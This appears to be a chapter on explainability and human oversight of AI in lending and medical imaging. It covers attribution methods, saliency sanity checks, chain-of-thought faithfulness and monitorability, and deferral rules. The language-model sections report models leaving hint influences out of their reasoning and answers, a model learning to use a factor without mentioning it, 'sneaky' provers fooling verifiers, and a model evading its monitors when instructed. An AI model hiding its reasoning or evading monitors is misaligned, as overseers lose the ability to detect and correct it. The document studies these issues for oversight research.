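Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights its altered copies of the input in a particular way, but that with its usual weights, its scores lack at least one of these properties.

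The proof doesn't specify how to calculate a prediction when only some of the features are known. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in the missing values with those of other applicants. This can create a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment, so the SHAP values partly reflect the model's predictions for people who can't exist.

### Counterfactual explanations

The €4,000 of extra income that would have got the applicant her loan is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that reverses a decision. For an application *x*, the program searches for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

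distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR.

The bank can check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model once. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is harder, and "smallest" depends on how the bank measures the size of a change. Someone has to decide whether €4,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years in the same job. The same refusal can therefore have several true counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which the applicant sees.

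### Randomising the network

Image models are often explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights a bird looks convincing whether or not the network used the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore erased what networks had learned and checked whether the maps changed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes two tests in which a saliency map should change if it depends on what a network has learned. The first test takes a network trained on ImageNet photographs and replaces its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers closest to the output. The second test shuffles the labels of images of digits and clothes before training. The networks trained this way memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images.

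The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map however the weights were changed. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, failed too.

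Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one. After the top layers were randomized, the pattern of positive and negative values bore no relation to the original, but the outline of the bird remained visible for several more stages. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

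*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. On images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, changed its output when the model's weights were randomized.

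However, passing this test shows very little. A program that converted a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would pass even though the dots explained nothing, because changing the weights would change the dots.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. Most considered two methods to disagree if they listed different top features, ranked the top features differently, or differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score.

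Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Suppose one method lists income, debt and postcode as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another lists debt, income and age. Two of the three features match, so the feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is zero.

They then compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which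 averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, because the methods measure different things. Suppose predicted risk falls by half a point for every €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns exactly the average. The gradient for income is −0.5, but her SHAP value for income is zero, because her income doesn't move her prediction away from the average. An officer who took the zero to mean that income doesn't matter would be wrong.

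Practitioners seem to have no reliable way to handle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would remove the conflict, but both explanations could still be misleading, and the bank would have to measure the retrained model's accuracy again.

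Earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that a developer can also build a model that discriminates but looks fair when explained with methods such as LIME and SHAP.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably show whether earning more would help a refused applicant.

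The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

A model with one feature shows why completeness causes problems. Suppose two models predict a 20% risk for an applicant who earns €40,000, and both average 12% across the comparison cases. Income then scores +8 points in both. But in one model risk falls as income rises above €40,000, while in the other risk rises for a while before falling. The applicant wants to know how earning more would affect her risk, and the explanations are identical even though the models differ on this. Whatever the models do near €40,000,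 someone can make the averages match by adjusting the predictions for incomes far from that level.

The proof rests on two assumptions:

- **The data:** the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes she is considering.
- **The model:** the bank's models are flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

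Suppose the officer uses the score to decide whether risk rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the rate at which he recognises a rising model, and specificity the rate at which he recognises a falling one, each for the model that is hardest for him. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so he can't guarantee that he does better than chance.

This statement is about the worst case, which a bank can avoid by restricting the model. If it trains the model so that more income never raises the predicted risk, everyone knows the direction of the effect in advance, but from the restriction, not the SHAP value. Because the statement is about the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained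 20 cases per network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they describe the model's behavior near the case without comparing the case with distant ones. The gradient is guaranteed to be accurate for sufficiently small changes.

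*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also reports a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then querying the model many times. To learn whether more income would help, the bank can run the application at 20 different incomes. If a tenth of the possible values would reveal an effect, 22 random queries have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding it. Testing combinations of features takes far more queries. Under the assumptions of their example, detecting a model's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000.

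### Faithfulness measurements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often measure faithfulness by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the model's confidence in a refusal drops from 0.9 to 0.5, those features mattered, and the explanation scores 0.4 on "comprehensiveness". The opposite test, "sufficiency", keeps only those features and checks whether confidence stays high.

These tests can conflict. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has missed payments or has high debts, and an applicant has both. An explanation that lists only the missed payments scores perfectly on sufficiency, because they are enough for a refusal. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because without them the model would still refuse her for her debts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such measures can rank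 the same two explanations in opposite orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another measure, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. Any complete method passes automatically, so a good result for SHAP on this measure is uninformative. Removal tests have a different weakness. A program can't delete someone's income, so it has to replace it with another value, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on this replacement. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that removal tests have "severe limitations".

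*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME across sets of almost equally accurate models. On its rank measure, 1 is perfect and random explanations score about 0. Both methods did fairly well on California house prices but poorly on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's scores. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and did not significantly predict whether an effect was positive or negative. That fits the impossibility theorem, which shows that such scores need not reveal an effect's direction.

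The table combines the randomisation tests from 2018 and 2021, the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on changing one feature, and the rank scores from *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. A dash means these studies give no result.

| Method | Randomised networks | Effect of changing a feature | Rank score: houses, wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Sometimes beats guessing on tables | – |
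| SmoothGrad | Passes with shuffled labels | Sometimes beats guessing on tables | – |
| GradCAM | Passes | – | – |
| Guided Backprop | Fails in 2018, passes the modified test in 2021 | – | – |
| Guided GradCAM | Fails | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Close to guessing | – |
| SHAP | A version for neural networks passes | Close to guessing | 0.63, 0.29 |
| LIME | – | Sometimes beats guessing on tables | 0.71, 0.31 |

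### Explanations for a stated purpose

Rudin objects that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases. But an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model. Wachter and colleagues propose using counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

Suppose a clerk entered the applicant's income as €36,000 when she earns €40,000. If the bank tells her that €4,000 more in income would have reversed the refusal, that explanation is enough for her to check her payslip and contest the decision. It might help the loan officer less, and only experiments on people can show whether explanations improve his decisions.

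An explanation that suits one purpose can fail at another. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with a version of Shapley values. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet if the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting that figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

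Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting one changes nothing, and the letter would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its choice of measure by the letter's purpose. They are more definite that a refused applicant learns more from a comparison with someone who only just qualified than from one with the well-above-average profile that the Wells Fargo researchers used to illustrate their method.

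An auditor looking for discrimination could change the postcode on thousands of past applications, run them through the black box again and count how many decisions change. Even if none changed, she would still have to check whether other entries, such as the applicant's employer, reveal the district.

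## Language models: readable reasoning and its cost

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They solve more problems when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, so developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Suppose the bank gives such a model a small firm's accounts and asks whether to lend. Before recommending a refusal, the model may write that sales fell by 20% and that the owner has already guaranteed two other loans. The loan officer can check both statements against the file.

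A chain of thought seems to provide explicability without reducing performance. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it comes before the answer, and the bank would want it anyway because it improves the answer. It is also part of the computation, since the model takes every token it has written as input when it generates the next one.

The text is still an incomplete account, because it leaves out the huge number of calculations the network performs between one token and the next. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning text much more in some tasks than in others. The officer therefore needs to know whether the chain of thought is faithful, and the developer needs to know whether keeping it readable makes the model less capable.

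### Hints that change the answer

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested faithfulness by planting hints. They asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

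Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%, according to Young. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the rate only modestly before it levelled off. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than older models that don't reason at length.

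Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions, 300 from a test of 57 academic subjects and 198 from a graduate-level science test. His hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints that were added text moved the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

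The rate depended heavily on the type of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt included a claim that the model had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation. It was 53.9% when a Stanford professor supposedly favoured that option, 77.7% when the hint revealed the automatic grader's expected answer, and 79.4% when the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If this pattern holds in lending, a chain of thought is more likely to omit the influence of a branch manager's friendly note about a client than that of a leaked document.

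The table gives results for five of the 12 models, as percentages of the switched answers.

| Model | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to keywords and a panel of models | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
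| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the method of judging mattered a great deal. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning could pass the keyword search but fail the stricter test if it mentions the professor's view, includes a plan to check it and then reaches the same wrong answer. For the professor hint, the keyword search gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%.

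DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the original experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge was more lenient. A single faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as mentioning them. Comparisons between models in the same test are more informative.

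The last two columns show that many models mention the hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they give the user. Across all 12 models, the average rates were about 87.5% for the reasoning and 28.6% for the answer. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, if the bank sends a refused applicant only the model's answer, the letter may omit a factor mentioned in the reasoning, although EU law entitles her to know the principles "actually applied" to her data.

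### From faithfulness to monitorability

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that a chain of thought can give an observer good warning of misbehaviour even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation. Hints are also a hard test of faithfulness, because a model can follow one without writing any steps. A model that has to combine three years of accounts is more likely to need to write out its reasoning, so what it relies on is more likely to appear in the text.

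Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour. The observer, or monitor, is often another language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
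- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- **Outcome:** researchers measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI's charts show each monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that flags 90% of the cases with the property and correctly clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

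In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The weakest results included a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This fits Young's low rates for hints that apply social pressure.

OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about that question than when they saw only its answer. A bank could use this method only on disputed cases, which would take little extra computing. But the method requires access to the full chain of thought, which some developers don't provide.

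### The price of leaving the reasoning alone

Training can make a chain of thought less informative. Suppose the bank's supplier scores the model's reasoning during training and deducts points whenever it mentions an applicant's postcode. The model can improve its score by no longer using the postcode, or by using it without mentioning it. The score is the same either way, but in the second case the text becomes less useful to the auditor.

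Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid training on the reasoning text. They call the performance this sacrifices the monitorability tax. The loss may be real, because feedback on reasoning can improve performance. Young cites mathematics research in which supervising each step of a solution worked better than supervising only the final answer.

OpenAI tries to hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its outputs during training, but in some training runs, some graders could read it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of those runs. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

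OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a different tradeoff. A developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The two may be about equally capable, but the smaller model is easier to monitor because it does more of its work in text. It also needs more computing for each answer. If the developer instead spent that extra computing on longer reasoning by the large model, the large model would be slightly more capable than the smaller one but harder to monitor.

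To compare these options, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the amount of computing used in initial training by a factor of up to about 100. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It tested capability only on mathematics, science and programming. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which would matter to a bank that promises customers an immediate decision.

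### Answers that weaker readers can check

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first left out such training and rewarded a language model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

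Kirchner and colleagues then made the model, which they called the prover, play a game against a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing in its initial training. The game alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns points for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

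The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so tricks that fooled it soon stop working. The training has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to deceive it. Real models achieve both only approximately.

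By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model had written before either kind of training. But the model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% with legibility training and 80% with training on correctness alone.

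The verifier's ability also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. So an answer that an expert can check may still be too hard for a customer to check.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the tax was too pessimistic, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to present it. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks. They trained one model, the solver, only to find correct answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover they trained with a method similar to that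 of Kirchner and colleagues answered only 22.3% correctly.

Kim and Lee used small models and did not test the solutions on human readers, so the tax may have disappeared without the solutions becoming as easy for people to check. They note that the older method may also have done poorly because their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

The translated solution is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver, even if the solver reached that answer by a different route. That is enough for arithmetic, because a reader who can verify every step doesn't need to know how the solver reached the answer. But when a model forecasts that a firm will default, an officer can check each figure in the argument and still be unable to verify the conclusion, so he has more reason to ask what the model really relied on.

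### Networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also try to make the network itself readable, rather than the text it produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI, forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person has a chance of tracing them.

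The models learned to write computer code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks and another registered which kind they were. A later component found the opening mark and copied its kind to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

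Another circuit controlled whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers predicted the error before seeing it, the result is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

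Readability requires a much greater sacrifice here than it does for an additive model on loan data. In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If a dense model cost €10,000 to train, a comparable sparse model would cost €1 million to €10 million. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

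Understanding the circuits also takes time. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes a trade-off between capability and interpretability, and says that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

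Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A developer could then keep the capable dense model, but the sparse one would be a simplified stand-in, and someone would have to test for each use whether it represents the dense model faithfully. These results are preliminary and cover two simple tasks.

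### Reasoning without text

Developers have a reason to move reasoning out of text altogether. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can pass on at most about 17 bits of information per token (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Its internal state might consist of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. If the model sends this state through some of its layers again instead of converting it into a token, it can keep much more of its intermediate work, but an observer has fewer written steps to read.

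Some of this happens in ordinary models too. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that larger models do more computing per token, which gives them more opportunity to work things out internally. The trade site Forkast reports that OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, goes further by using "recurrent depth", a design that repeats internal steps in this way. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention the design.

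### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A chain of thought that a model can control is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

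In the system card for Astra, its detailed report on the model, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appears at most lengths of output, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain it. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but had warned that it might in larger ones. It is unclear whether the size of the training run, the reported recurrent design or something else caused the decrease.

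OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably stays within the limits people set for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Less misbehaviour could by itself leave less incriminating text to find. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

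The company now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Outsiders can check part of the trend because OpenAI has published code and data for its monitorability evaluations and added results for several older models. Some of the tests use private data and remain closed.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the chain of thought. Korbak and many co-authors (2025), several of them from OpenAI, argued that monitoring it was valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recounts. On this view, developers should protect readable reasoning while they have it, even if performance suffers somewhat. Others, such as Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), rely more on reading a model's internal representations.

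Inspecting a model's internal states can reveal information that its text leaves out. Young cites research which found that these states contained signs of whether an answer was correct that were missing from the written reasoning. But explanations based on a model's internals can be too large for an auditor to check by hand. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier method that could explain a dense model's behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

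OpenAI regards the two approaches as complementary, and its evaluations could test either kind of monitor. After the results for Astra, it also called for ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought. For a bank, the text is still much easier to use. An officer can read a paragraph about a firm's debts without special training, as long as he checks its claims against the file and remembers that it may leave out what decided the case.

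## How human oversight is built into a system

A loan officer who reads a model's reasoning can act on it only if he has time to check it and the authority to overrule the model. The system's builder has to decide what the officer sees, when his judgement is required, what he can change, how long he has and who checks his work. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but leaves most of these choices open.

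*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for designing human oversight. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal is not overseeing the model.

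### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, with their own tools and rules.

One example is software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. In the task layer, the software highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist then reads the scan, writes the report and alerts the surgeons if necessary. Because the layers describe roles rather than individuals, she is also an overseer if she notices that the software has wrongly marked a calcium deposit as blood and overrules it.

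Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three parts. In real-time oversight, the radiologist corrects individual outputs before they harm a patient. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and designers study results over weeks or months, and can retrain the model, redesign the interface or restrict the software to certain patients. In compliance oversight, compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital and vendor meet their legal and contractual duties, and regulators can withdraw certification.

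Each part needs a different kind of explicability:

| Oversight | What it needs | For head CT scans | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reasons for one output | The highlighted region, a confidence score and the software's known weaknesses | While reading each scan |
| Systemic | Error patterns over many outputs | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, replays of past cases | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates |
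| Compliance | Records that an auditor can trace | Logs of outputs and responses, approved uses, incident reports | At periodic audits and after serious incidents |

Only real-time oversight depends on understanding why the software flagged a particular scan. A safety team that reviews results monthly can count the bleeds the software missed on each scanner without knowing how the network works, though it would have more trouble finding the cause. The radiologist sees one scan at a time and probably wouldn't notice if most of the misses came from one scanner. But the monthly review comes too late for the patients whose bleeds the software missed.

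### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If a patient moves during a scan and the software can't process the blurred images, the radiologist reads them unaided. Error detection is harder, because the radiologist has to recognise a wrong output from software that seems to be working normally. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the radiologist and the software together do better than either would alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means she must leave correct outputs as they are as well as catch the wrong ones.

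In the hypothetical comparison of the bank's two models, the officer's review of the rule list raised accuracy from 90% to 94%, which shows error detection. It would show synergy only if the officer scored below 94% working alone, and the bank would have to test him without the model to find out.

### What the overseer sees

Monitoring can fail because a warning sign never reaches the overseer, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. All three can happen with head CT scans. If a technical fault keeps a scan from reaching the AI server, the radiologist sees no flag and may assume that the software found nothing. If most flags are false alarms, she may stop paying attention to them. She may also trust a highlighted region that doesn't reflect what the network used, as with some of the saliency maps that failed the randomisation tests.

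A confidence score helps the person reading the scans only if it is calibrated. For example, about 90% of the scans with a score of 0.9 for bleeding should show bleeding. The safety team has to check calibration, because the check requires hundreds of scans with known outcomes.

### When the system asks for a decision

A builder can have a person review every output, or use deferral, a rule that sends some cases to a person, usually those with the model's lowest confidence scores. Suppose the bank's model gets 400 of 10,000 applications wrong, and 200 of those errors are among the 1,000 applications with the lowest scores. If officers decide these 1,000 instead and get 10% of them wrong, they make 100 errors in place of the model's 200, and the total falls from 400 to 300. At six minutes per file, the review takes 100 hours.

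The result depends on whether the officers read the files. If they pass 800 of the 1,000 without reading them, the model's 160 errors in those files remain. The 200 files they read still contain 20 errors after review, which brings the total to 380.

| Arrangement | Errors in deferred files | Errors in the rest | Total errors | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 400 | 400 | 0 hours |
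| Defer 1,000, officers read all | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 hours |
| Defer 1,000, officers read 200 | 180 | 200 | 380 | 20 hours |
| Defer only the 200 least certain, officers read all | 20 | 335 | 355 | 20 hours |
| Defer 1,000 at random, officers read all | 100 | 360 | 460 | 100 hours |

The fourth row assumes that the 200 least certain files contain 65 of the model's errors. If the officers have only 20 hours, it is better for the bank to send them those 200 files than to send 1,000 and let them skip most.

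Deferral reduces errors only where people are more accurate than the model. On the 1,000 uncertain files the model is wrong 20% of the time and the officers 10%. On the other 9,000 the model is wrong only about 2% of the time, so officers who still erred on 10% would make things worse. If they reviewed everything, they would spend 1,000 hours and raise the total to 1,000 errors. (In reality they would probably make fewer mistakes on easy files.)

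A deferral rule should therefore compare the two risks and include the cost of review:

defer if chance the model is wrong > chance the officer is wrong + cost of review

The last term expresses the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of one error. If a wrong decision costs the bank €600 and six minutes of an officer's time costs €6, the term is 0.01. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the cost of a review varies when reviewers have limited capacity. One more file adds little when the officers are idle, but it delays other applicants when fifty are already waiting.

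According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues brought human experts' decisions into the calculation of when a model should defer in 2018. Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialize in cases that people find hard. Others add a deferral rule to a finished model, which is the only option for a bank that has bought its model.

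Both kinds of rule miss errors that the model makes confidently. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, measured a similar problem in a commercial tool for head CT scans. Hospitals cannot see inside such a tool, so they trained five other models for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of doubt. The tool was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it in 454 of these cases, but all five repeated its mistake in the other 138, mostly because the bleeding was extremely subtle or something else closely resembled it.

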